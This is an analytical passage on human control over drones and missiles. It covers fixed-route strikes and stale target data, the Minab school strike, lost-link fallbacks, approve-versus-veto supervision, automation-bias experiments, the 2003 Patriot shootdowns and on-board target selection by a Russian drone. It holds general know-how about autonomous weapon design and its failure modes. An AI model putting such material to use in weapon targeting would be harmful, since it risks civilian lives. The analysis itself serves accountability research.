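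More human control over drones has not given the people of Kyiv more protection. A Ukrainian defence ministry source told the Kyiv Independent that the drones now operate much like the small piloted drones used on the front line, and the newspaper describes operators hunting civilian infrastructure in the city. A camera and a link let an operator call off an attack when civilians appear, but they also help an operator who intends to harm civilians find them. Human control makes a lawful judgment possible and the decision easier to attribute, but the operator may still have an unlawful purpose.

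### What fixing the route settles

An aircraft that can fly to only one place is, in some ways, easy to govern. Before launch, reviewers can inspect the whole route, check it against the no-strike list and confirm that it ends where the commander intended. Barring a fault or interference, the drone will not divert towards a lorry that resembles a launcher. Its arrival time is also predictable, so planners can choose an hour when a site is likely to be empty.

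Responsibility for the choice of target is also easier to trace. An analyst measured the target's coordinates, a planner entered them and, if the procedures worked, a commander approved the target. An inquiry with access to records of these steps can trace the strike back to a person. If the route only leads to a search area where software picks the target, the stored coordinates do not explain the choice.

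However, a coordinate shows where people sent the weapon but not why. Two officers might approve the same building, one after studying recent pictures for an hour and the other while clearing a list of several hundred targets before midnight, and the stored route would be identical. To tell the two approvals apart, an investigator needs the target folder, the dates of its pictures, and a record of when people opened and approved it.

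A fixed route also removes the chance to notice a change and fulfil the duty to cancel the attack. Planners therefore have to compensate beforehand by choosing targets that are unlikely to change and checking them as late as possible. How well this works depends on how old the information is when the weapon arrives.

### Five hours without a check

Suppose a drone has to fly 900 km at 180 km/h, so it arrives five hours after launch. Suppose also that someone checked the site at launch and found it empty, and that civilians arrive there at random, once every ten hours on average.

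In five hours, the expected number of arrivals is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. If arrivals are independent and happen at a steady average rate, the chance of none is *e*^(−0.5), or 61%, where *e* is a constant of about 2.718. The chance that at least one civilian arrives is therefore about 39%. For a missile that flies towards the same site for 30 seconds, the expected number of arrivals is about 0.0008, and the chance of at least one is about 0.08%.

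The chance depends on the site as much as on the weapon, as the same calculation shows for other cases:

| Average time between arrivals | 30 seconds of flight | 20 minutes of flight | 5 hours of flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours (a remote hilltop) | 0.008% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 10 hours (the example above) | 0.08% | 3% | 39% |
| 1 hour (a building on a town's edge) | 0.8% | 28% | 99% |

Someone is less likely to arrive at the remote hilltop during a five-hour flight than at the building on the edge of town during a twenty-minute flight. A rule based only on flight time, or only on the type of target, would not account for this.

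These figures depend on assumptions that often don't hold in real places. The calculation gives the chance that somebody arrives, which is higher than the chance that somebody is there when the drone hits. If visitors stay for an hour on average and then leave, the chance that at least one is there at the end of the five hours falls to about 9.5%. The calculation also treats arrivals as independent, but families and work crews arrive together, so a single arrival may put many people at risk.

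The steady rate is the weakest assumption. A school that is empty when a drone takes off at four in the morning will be full if the drone arrives at nine. An average over the whole day would hide this change, which a planner could predict from the school's timetable. For such places, it is more useful to consider what normally happens at the hour of arrival.

The example also makes the favorable assumption that planners check the target at the moment of launch. In practice, they may be working from an earlier picture. If that picture was already twelve hours old at launch, the information is seventeen hours old when the drone reaches the target, and the chance of at least one arrival rises to 82%. For the missile the chance is 70%, despite its short flight. The age of the information at impact is its age at launch plus the time in flight. A drone without a link adds a long flight time, but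 even a fast weapon can strike on outdated information if that information was already old at launch.

### How a strike on coordinates goes wrong

If the target information is out of date, the weapon still works as designed. It hits the stored point, and the point matches the object in the target folder, but the object has changed. Outsiders can often use commercial satellite pictures to establish whether the place changed between the date of the intelligence and the day of the attack.

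A weapon given the wrong coordinates can also hit them accurately, but it strikes the wrong place. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress two months later that his agency had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. An officer had estimated the headquarters' position from street addresses, using a method unsuited to the task, and picked the wrong building. Databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its former address, and several layers of review missed the mistake because each relied on the same records.

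A simpler mistake occurred in Afghanistan in December 2001, when a member of an American team was using a satellite receiver to pass on a target's position. According to press accounts, he changed the battery, and the restarted device displayed its own position instead of the enemy's. He sent that position, and the bomb hit it, killing three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. Comparing the stored coordinate with the intended target's name and description can reveal this kind of error before launch, as long as the two come from different sources.

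Position errors look different to an outside observer, because the weapon misses the stored point. Jamming may force a drone to rely on its inertial sensors, whose errors grow over time, and spoofing may lead it steadily off course. Ukraine's air force regularly counts stray drones separately from those it shoots down. In September 2024 a Russian Shahed crossed from Belarus into Latvia and crashed with its explosive charge on board. The Latvian armed forces concluded that Russia had not aimed it at Latvia. Interference is a plausible cause in such cases, but a fault or a badly entered route could have the same effect. Investigators can check for interference by looking for other aircraft that strayed in the area at the same time, or for ships and airliners that reported bad satellite signals.

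Without the stored route, outsiders may be unable to tell these failures apart. A crater in a playground 400 metres from a barracks could mean that jamming pushed the drone off course, that someone mistyped a coordinate or that someone chose the playground. A drone damaged by air defences can also fall almost anywhere. Usually only the armed force that launched the drone has the record that would settle the question, so outsiders largely depend on that force to investigate and publish its findings.

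### The school in Minab

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), two American Tomahawk missiles struck a school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. A Tomahawk is a pilotless cruise missile rather than a drone, but it also flies to its target along a route that planners prepared. The strike therefore raises the same question as an attack by a drone on a pre-programmed route would, which is what people knew when they chose the coordinates.

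The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has held back its report. Advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would not be published until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (2026). The known details of the American inquiry therefore come from anonymous officials.

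In their account, as the Los Angeles Times reports it, the main problem was old target data. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and American records still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures show that walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst reportedly noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main database from which planners draw their targets, so for years the correct information did not reach the people who needed it.

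Later checks might have caught the error. The officials said that an order to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours had left little time for review. Some staff expected Maven, the software they used to handle targets, to flag stale intelligence, but the officials could not explain why. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the strike. Such reviews had become routine, though not compulsory, before Hegseth cut the teams by about 90%. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about this site.

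United Nations investigators, who did not have access to the American file, reached a harsher conclusion. They found that the school was the intended point of impact and ruled out both a stray missile and spillover from an attack on the base next door, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). If they are right, position error was not the cause. They also said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The officials' account does not mention this. Planners may therefore have had two reasons for the strike, an old classification and a newer tip, neither properly checked.

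The investigators called the strike a war crime on the ground of recklessness. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), on the campaigning website Antiwar.com, opens with the broader claim that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". In the passages he quotes from the report, the investigators describe forces that aimed at the building and acted "wilfully", in a legal sense that includes recklessness about what the building was. That is different from knowing it was a school and wanting to hit one. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding.

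Both accounts suggest that the evidence behind the strike was out of date. The school had been separate from the base for at least eight years, while the missiles were in the air for only a short time. Newer Tomahawks can receive a new target in flight, but that would have helped only if someone had doubted the original one. A crew that watched the site for two hours beforehand, as in the remotely piloted strike, might well have seen children. So might an analyst with a recent picture and time to look at it, and that check was possible with any weapon.

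### When the link fails

Aircraft under supervised control also depend on stored instructions when supervision breaks down. The link may be lost for a few seconds behind a mountain or for the rest of the flight under heavy jamming. Most large drones then follow a fallback plan, which might be to continue for a while, climb or circle to try to regain contact, and finally fly home and land by themselves. If only the crew can release the drone's missiles, it cannot attack without the link, so the stored instructions control its flight but not the decision to kill.

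The fallback can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test in Maryland and did not follow its stored instructions to turn back. It flew some 37 km and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault. A year earlier, an American fighter had shot down a Reaper, an armed drone, over northern Afghanistan because it had stopped responding and was heading for the border. Both aircraft were expensive and meant to return, so their owners had good reason to make the fallback work.

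A one-way attack drone has worse options, because it is not built to land. Its designers and planners can program it to respond to a lost link by crashing in an empty area, destroying itself in the air or carrying on to the target. If it carries on, a supervised attack becomes a fixed-coordinate strike in mid-flight. Beskrestnov said that destroying the relay stations would not stop Russia's raids, because the drones would revert to standard attacks on GPS coordinates.

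The instruction a drone follows when it loses its link is therefore a decision about the use of force, although it may look like a technical setting. An investigator should ask who chose it, whether the commander knew of it, and whether anyone assessed the target on the assumption that nobody would be watching when the drone reached it. An officer who approves a strike because "an operator can always abort" has not approved an attack that the drone carries out without the operator.

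Official descriptions of such a fallback may reveal little about it, as Ukraine's best-known drone operation, "Spider's Web", shows. On 1 June 2025 the SBU, Ukraine's security service, launched small drones from lorries near several air bases deep inside Russia and attacked the bombers parked there. President Zelensky said that the operation involved 117 drones, each with its own operator. A few days later the SBU said that its control system had combined artificial intelligence with manual intervention by operators. It said that some drones had lost their signal and continued the mission using artificial intelligence along a planned route, and that their warheads went off automatically when they touched their designated targets.

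This account fits more than one of the reference missions. If the drone flew along stored points to the parking place of a particular bomber, it carried out a fixed-coordinate strike, and the "artificial intelligence" may have been only an autopilot. If an operator had marked the bomber on the screen and the drone followed its image, this was operator-designated homing. News reports at the time said that developers had trained software on old Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum to recognise the aircraft and their weak points. Such software could steer a drone onto an aircraft that a person had chosen. It could also select whichever bomber it found at the end of the route, which would be on-board target selection.

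The SBU referred to a designated target, which favours the first two readings, but it did not say who designated the target or whether "target" meant one aircraft or a type of aircraft. Outsiders have not examined the software. The risk to civilians was probably low under any reading, because the flights were short and the targets stood on military airfields. If a drone used the same fallback over a town, five hours from home, these questions would need much fuller answers.

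## Supervising an aircraft in flight

While the data link holds, a person can supervise a drone throughout its mission. The supervisor may have to approve each attack, may have a set time to veto it, or may only be able to abort the whole mission. Officials can call any of these arrangements human oversight. The arrangements differ most when the supervisor is busy, distracted or unsure.

### Approve, veto or abort

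While a drone searches a valley for mobile rocket launchers, its software could match a lorry carrying pipes to the stored profile of a launcher.

If the supervisor has to approve each attack, the drone circles while the supervisor studies the picture, wonders whether the long objects are launch tubes, and checks who is standing nearby. If the supervisor does nothing, the lorry drives on. If the supervisor has a veto instead, the same picture appears next to a countdown, and the drone attacks if the supervisor is looking at another screen. A supervisor who can only abort may never see the lorry, because the screen might show just the drone's position and the search area, with a command to call the drone back.

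| | Approving each attack | Vetoing within a set time | Aborting the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor must know | What this object is, who is near it, and whether the attack fits the orders | The same, and how much time is left | Whether the area, the target type and the purpose still make sense |
| Time available | As long as the drone can wait and the target stays | The countdown | Until the next attack, which may be hard to predict |
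| If the supervisor does nothing | No attack | The attack goes ahead | The mission continues, with any attacks in it |

Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale puts approval at L3 and both veto and abort at L4. But an abort is much less selective than a veto. A supervisor who can only abort and has doubts about one lorry can save it only by giving up the search for every launcher in the valley, which is a strong reason to let a doubtful attack go ahead.

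Engineers often use an older scale with ten levels, which Cummings and Guerlain applied to missile control in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a restricted time to veto before it acts. Moving from level 5 to level 6 means that a person who does not respond permits the action instead of refusing it. If the link fails, a drone that needs approval cannot attack unless someone has stored a fallback that lets it, whereas a drone under a veto may attack when the countdown ends.

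### Sixty seconds per request

If a supervisor needs one minute to review each proposed attack, 40 proposals an hour take up two thirds of the supervisor's time. Sixty proposals fill the whole hour, leaving no time to pause or return to a doubtful case.

A queue forms well before that point, because requests come in bunches. If they arrive independently at a steady average rate, and the supervisor takes exactly 60 seconds over each one in turn, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

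wait = 60 × *u* ÷ (2 × (1 − *u*)) seconds

Here *u* is the share of the supervisor's time that reviews take up.

| Requests per hour | Share of time taken | Chance that the supervisor is free when a request arrives | Average wait before the review begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 67% | 15 seconds |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 40 | 67% | 33% | 1 minute |
| 54 | 90% | 10% | 4.5 minutes |
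| 60 | 100% | 0% | Grows without limit |

With a 15-second veto window, the attack begins when the supervisor is only a quarter of the way through this 60-second review, even if the supervisor receives just one request all day. A 60-second window is long enough only if the supervisor is free when the request arrives. At 40 requests an hour, that happens one time in three.

A supervisor could veto any attack that seems unclear and review it afterwards. This would make a short veto period safer, but only if commanders accept that many sound attacks will be cancelled. If they accept that, they could just as well require the supervisor's approval for each attack and let the request lapse when time runs out.

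Reviews also take longer when one person supervises several aircraft, because the supervisor has to work out what has changed since last looking at each one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, estimated how many drones one operator could handle. When they included waiting times in a simulation of several similar drones, the predicted number fell by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. The number still fell by 36% in a highly automated system managed by exception, where operators stepped in only when something seemed wrong. An estimate of ten drones per operator would therefore fall to about six in that system and about three in the worst simulated case.

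*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, found that people given a missile-planning task also used the automation significantly more often when time was short. How they solved the problem did not change significantly, so the extra use is not evidence that they had stopped thinking.

Armed forces have strong reasons to reduce the number of people per decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American army corps using Maven, the targeting software mentioned in connection with Minab, needed twenty staff to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Much of this reduction may come from work that software does well, such as combining databases. But if the number of proposed targets stays the same or rises, each remaining person has more targets to judge.

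### When the machine disagrees

Workload matters partly because rushed supervisors do not reliably catch the machine's mistakes. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people abandon their own judgment when a robot contradicts it in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*.

In the first experiment, 135 students each took part in 12 simulated drone missions. In each mission, the student saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the student chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile. To make the students take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot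 told students it could make mistakes, but it could not interpret the pictures at all and disagreed with the student at random half the time.

The researchers then repeated the task online with 423 American adults.

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
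| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the online group's accuracy was worse than chance. The robot's human appearance made little difference. People changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid and in 65.1% with a machine that showed its assessment only in a text box. A military console without a face or a voice could plausibly have a similar effect.

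People who kept their answer after the robot agreed with it were about 16 points more confident on a scale of 100, although the robot's agreement was worthless. A supervisor may therefore feel that two independent judgments support an attack when there is only one.

Some results are more encouraging. People who had been right at first were less likely to give way to the machine's advice than people who had been wrong. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", so a machine's advice may be less likely to persuade people to attack than to persuade them not to. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set time before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. Both measures suit a supervisor who approves attacks, but they don't fit easily into a 15-second countdown.

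*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a much larger sample, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, which were partly hidden. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and were told it came from either an algorithm or a human analyst. They could change their answer after seeing the advice.

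Participants changed their answers in 23% of the cases where they received advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little more, and 16% among those who knew most. The researchers interpret this as overconfidence among beginners, whose slight familiarity with AI leads them to trust it before they have learned where it fails. For a commander choosing supervisors, a short introductory course could therefore be worse than no course or a thorough one. But the rates include changes that corrected a mistake, so they measure reliance on the adviser rather than error.

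The volunteers were also poor at the task. In practice rounds with no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so it is hard to distinguish automation bias from sensible reliance on advice in these conditions.

Cummings had earlier studied a decision closer to real military practice. The US Navy was developing a Tomahawk missile that commanders could redirect in flight, and it expected to launch as many as 128 in one strike. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to choose which missile to send. Cummings and Guerlain trained 70 engineering students for about an hour and a half, then tested the 64 who passed a quiz, using paper mock-ups of the display. One version showed the data on each missile, and the other also marked the computer's suggestions.

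The test revealed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the results. The designers therefore kept automation of the retargeting decision to a minimum. The computer did the tedious work of ruling out missiles without enough fuel or with the wrong warhead. An officer made the final choice because he or she might have information the algorithm lacked, such as an intelligence warning that another target would soon appear. However, the students in the test only had to choose a missile and did not have to judge whether the target was lawful.

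### From volunteers to trained crews

These experiments show that sensible people who are trying hard can defer to a bad machine, but not how often a trained crew would do so. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests with military personnel. Crews know their equipment, talk to one another and answer to a commander, but they also work long shifts under far more stress than a student asked to remember twelve pictures.

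In the closest test so far, in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 officer cadets at West Point, the American army academy. They compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. When the algorithm's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and skill in the practice rounds. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. This information made almost no difference to how often the public changed their answers.

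The 8.3% is not directly comparable with Holbrook's 58.3%, so the two figures don't show that cadets resist machines seven times better than students. Holbrook's figure covers only cases in which the robot disagreed. Kahn and colleagues appear to have also counted trials in which the participant had made the same mistake as the algorithm and so had no reason to switch, because their count is close to the total number of easier trials with an algorithm as adviser. The same problem affects their finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, since some of those participants may already have been right.

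The reason for the cadets' advantage is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest military and AI training, but do not claim to have proved it. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a daily topic, and the cadets took it in 2025. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Cadets in their early twenties also have less experience than the officers Kahn and colleagues would like to see tested next.

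People in military settings may distrust a machine's moral advice and still rely on its facts. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. One called the system "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". Relying on its facts could still be dangerous, because a supervisor who would never let software decide whether a killing is justified may accept its label of "launcher" for the lorry, and that label makes the moral question look easy. Participants' own accounts are weak evidence that they did not defer to the system, since people who defer to a machine may not notice it.

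*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a case study of pilots that display design can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users. Very reliable software may make this bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. If software is wrong once in 500 proposals, a supervisor may go for weeks without seeing a reason to doubt it.

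Volunteers in the aircraft studies had to answer every time, so the studies measured how often people followed bad advice, but not how often people fail to act because nothing has prompted them. When a supervisor can only veto or abort an attack, failing to act is the error that allows a wrongful attack to go ahead.

### Air defence and the Patriot shootdowns

Air defence crews have supervised automated weapons in the field for decades. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as a missile heading for the battery, and the battery's crew received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly.

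The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Ten days later, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. The software had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Paul Scharre's later account, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently as a precaution. The system was set to fire automatically, so it fired as soon as they were ready. People were present throughout, but the officer had not realised that the order would allow the system to fire.

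Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. Individual automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if procedures tell operators to trust a system more than they should, the senior officers who wrote those procedures are at fault. An operator who follows such an instruction may be obeying orders rather than showing bias.

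Conditions in Iraq made false alarms especially likely to kill friendly crews. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired few ballistic missiles. Before trusting an alarm, a supervisor needs to know that when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny error rate can produce more false missile alarms than real ones.

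Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined human involvement in four that had shot down civilian or friendly military aircraft. They found that, as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. Their remaining role was small but "impossibly complex". They had little to do most of the time, and then had to detect a software error within seconds.

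Bode and Watts set three conditions for real control, in addition to being able to stop an attack. Operators must understand how the system picks its targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the system's output. The Tornado case fell short on each. The operators had little training in the software's false alarms, poor communications with the rest of the air defence network, and only a minute to question what they saw.

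The report has limits as evidence. Bode and Watts chose cases that had ended in disaster, so their work cannot show how often supervisors prevented one. They published it with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, and they support a new treaty. Also, not all air defence disasters show too much trust in machines. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In two slightly different accounts, the ship's combat system was more accurate than the crew. Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected the system's correct identification of the aircraft. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending.

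The Patriot accidents are still a serious problem for relying on vetoes. Amoroso and Tamburrini make their exception for purely defensive systems, where a person often can't approve each shot in time. The supervisor of a drone over a valley is seldom so short of time. If the drone can circle for ten minutes while someone checks the lorry, the need for speed does not justify giving the supervisor only a veto.

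### Drones that fly with a fighter

Several air forces are developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. The drones steer themselves in formation, carry sensors and may carry missiles, while a person nearby gives them tasks. In 2025 the US Air Force described an exercise in Florida in which crews in an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two drones. A person who controls where a drone flies does not necessarily have authority over its weapons, so an investigator has to establish the two separately.

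Someone who wants to question the person who authorised a drone's attack can't assume it was the nearest pilot. In an Australian test in December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a drone that Boeing developed in Australia, flew with an F/A-18F fighter and destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. The fighter's crew found and tracked the target, but according to Boeing, an operator on a third aircraft authorised the attack. That aircraft was an E-7A Wedgetail, which carries a large radar and a crew to manage the air battle.

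American officials also say their new drones fly largely by themselves while people decide about weapons. This could mean that a person approves each shot, or that a person approves a kind of target in a block of airspace and leaves the drone to find it. Someone has judged the particular aircraft that the missile hits only in the first case.

Sharing the work with a Wedgetail makes sense, because a fighter pilot has little time. If four drones request permission at once and the pilot needs a minute for each, the last answer comes after four minutes. In that time, two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 900 km/h, get 120 km closer. The pilot will probably shorten the review, or rely on identification that somebody completed earlier. An operator on another aircraft has more time and a wider radar picture, but depends on a data link that an enemy will try to jam.

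Hepworth and colleagues argue that the human role has to shift from "control" to "command" as machines become more capable and each person directs more of them. This describes the workload well, but a pilot who cannot examine four requests would still lack the same information as a commander. A broad order is easier to justify over an ocean where every aircraft is known to be hostile than where airliners are also flying.

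### Signs that supervision is only nominal

Outsiders rarely see a supervisor at work, but they may obtain a log of requests, answers and times. Some patterns in that log should raise suspicion.

A near-total approval rate does not by itself show whether a supervisor was careless, or was careful and had good software. If a supervisor approved 995 of 1,000 proposed attacks, the approvals may have been automatic, or they may have been correct if analysts had already removed the doubtful cases. An investigator can compare the rate with how often the proposals turned out to be wrong, or with how the same supervisor responded to errors planted in an exercise.

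Very short review times seem more informative, since nobody can study a street in three seconds, but the timing may have started after the supervisor had already been watching the target. The crew that watched the warehouse for two hours could approve the strike in three seconds and still have given it more thought than most crews do. The useful figure is the time from the supervisor's first view of the target to the decision, together with what else the supervisor was doing. Even a long time doesn't guarantee a correct decision, as the 2021 Kabul strike showed.

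Reported review times can also be disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that some had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom Lavender, a targeting database, had marked as a suspected militant. Israel's military rejected the report's description of the system. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the Washington Post, call it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds. They think the outcome reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. If so, an investigator would need the order that set that threshold, rather than the log of individual reviews.

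The longer a log runs without a refusal, the stronger the evidence that the supervisor is approving attacks that should be refused. Suppose that 2% of proposals deserve refusal and the supervisor catches every one. The chance of finding no refusals among 50 proposals is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Among 500 it is about 0.004%. The 2% is an estimate, and better software would lower it. Some systems may record only approved attacks, and a supervisor may have stopped others by radio or by asking for another look. An investigator should therefore find out how a refusal would have entered the log before concluding that there were none.

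## When the aircraft selects the target

A drone that flies without a link doesn't leave the log of approvals and refusals that a supervisor would, and the people who launched it can't say what its camera saw. To find out whether a person chose the target, an investigator has to know what the software did with the images. The same camera can follow an object that an operator has marked, recognise a place that planners have stored, or search for something to attack.

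### Following, matching and searching

In operator-designated homing, the operator marks a patch of the image and the software finds that patch in each new image. The software does not need to recognise the patch as a vehicle, and it would track an animal in the same way.

Soldiers call this "locking on", which sounds as if the drone chooses the target. Danylo Polozhukhno, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said his unit's drones lock on to targets, track them and steer themselves over the last few metres, always with a person involved. He said the unit does not use drones that select and hit targets without an operator. His remarks appear in 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* ("Autonomous Ukrainian Drone Secretly Destroyed Russian Soldiers", 2026).

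When a drone is following a marked vehicle, its typical mistake is to switch to another one. For example, the marked vehicle drives behind trees, a similar one comes out on the other side, and the drone strikes a vehicle that nobody chose. The switch may be a simple fault. But if the designers allowed the software to look for something similar after losing its target, they let it do a small search of its own, and an investigator should ask how far and for how long it could search.

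Software can also match images from the drone's sensors with a stored picture of one known object, such as a particular bridge. The match corrects errors in the drone's position, but planners still chose the bridge before launch, so the mission remains close to a fixed-coordinate strike. This only holds for objects that stay where they are and look different from their neighbours. A stored photograph of one army lorry matches every lorry of the same model, so even if the planners had a single lorry in mind, they have given the drone a type of target rather than a specific one.

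When the aircraft searches for a target, its software looks for a type of object. Developers train the software on thousands of pictures to sort what it sees into broad categories such as "military truck" or "person", as International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains. In a common design, the software scores how well each object fits the category and treats any score above a threshold as a match. People choose the area, the category and the threshold, and the software then selects the individual target.

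| Use of the camera | What people choose | What the software settles | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a marked object | This vehicle, in flight | Where the vehicle is now | A swap to a similar vehicle |
| Matching one known object | This bridge, before launch | Where the bridge is | A strike on a look-alike |
| Searching for a type | An area, a category and a threshold | Which object to attack | A strike on something that only resembles the category |

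The software selects the target when the last human decision leaves several objects that the drone could attack. An investigator can test for this by asking the last person who made a decision to point to the target. An operator who chose a vehicle on a screen can do so, as can a planner who chose a bridge on a map. A commander who sent a drone to search a valley can point only to the search area, because the software chose what to attack within it.

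Some cases fall in between. If a commander knows that one enemy warship is alone in a stretch of ocean, "the ship in that square" identifies it as well as a name would, until other ships sail in. The size of the area and the length of the search therefore matter as much as the software. Even simple software can select a target. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles and dives at radar transmitters, and its operators need not know which transmitter it will find.

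A pre-programmed route can end in a search, with the software selecting a target once the aircraft reaches the end of the route. Even if the route leads to a single address, the software may still select among several objects there, as Ukrainian investigators believe happened in Zaporizhzhia.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front line. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* ("Russia Is Testing a New AI Weapon. There Are First Victims"), a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. A 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, died.

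Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that software on the drone had picked its target. Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, sets out the evidence in *NYT* (2026). The evidence comes from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and of others of the same model, the Molniya. They believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a specific place, such as a petrol station, where the software picks the final target, such as a propane tank.

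| What the investigators found | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas for an operator, and no radio signals from any of the roughly six drones in the group | Nobody steered the drone in flight | Whether it was flying to stored coordinates |
| Pictures of terrain in the drone's computer | The drone could keep to its course by camera | Whether the camera served only for navigation |
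| A small Nvidia computer, of a kind on open sale for a few hundred dollars | The drone could process images on board | What the images were for |
| Code showing the kinds of target that developers had trained the software to recognise and attack | The drone could search for a type | Whether it did so in its last seconds |

Most of this evidence fits a strike on fixed coordinates equally well. Rzeczpospolita notes that the missing antennas alone would not prove an autonomous choice, because the drone could have been following a pre-programmed route. The missing antennas do rule out a target marked by an operator on a screen, which requires a link. Only the code can show whether the drone just flew to a place or also searched for a target there. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the system as a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual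 reality to track particular objects.

The public case that the drone that struck the city on 6 July chose its target rests on what Ukrainian officials and experts say they found in its computer, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The officials said the computer was unencrypted, so experts could read its contents. Reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode and photographed the Nvidia module in each, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictured device was its product. According to Meduza, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that if the findings were confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. She called the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous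 AI, though that does not establish what this particular drone did.

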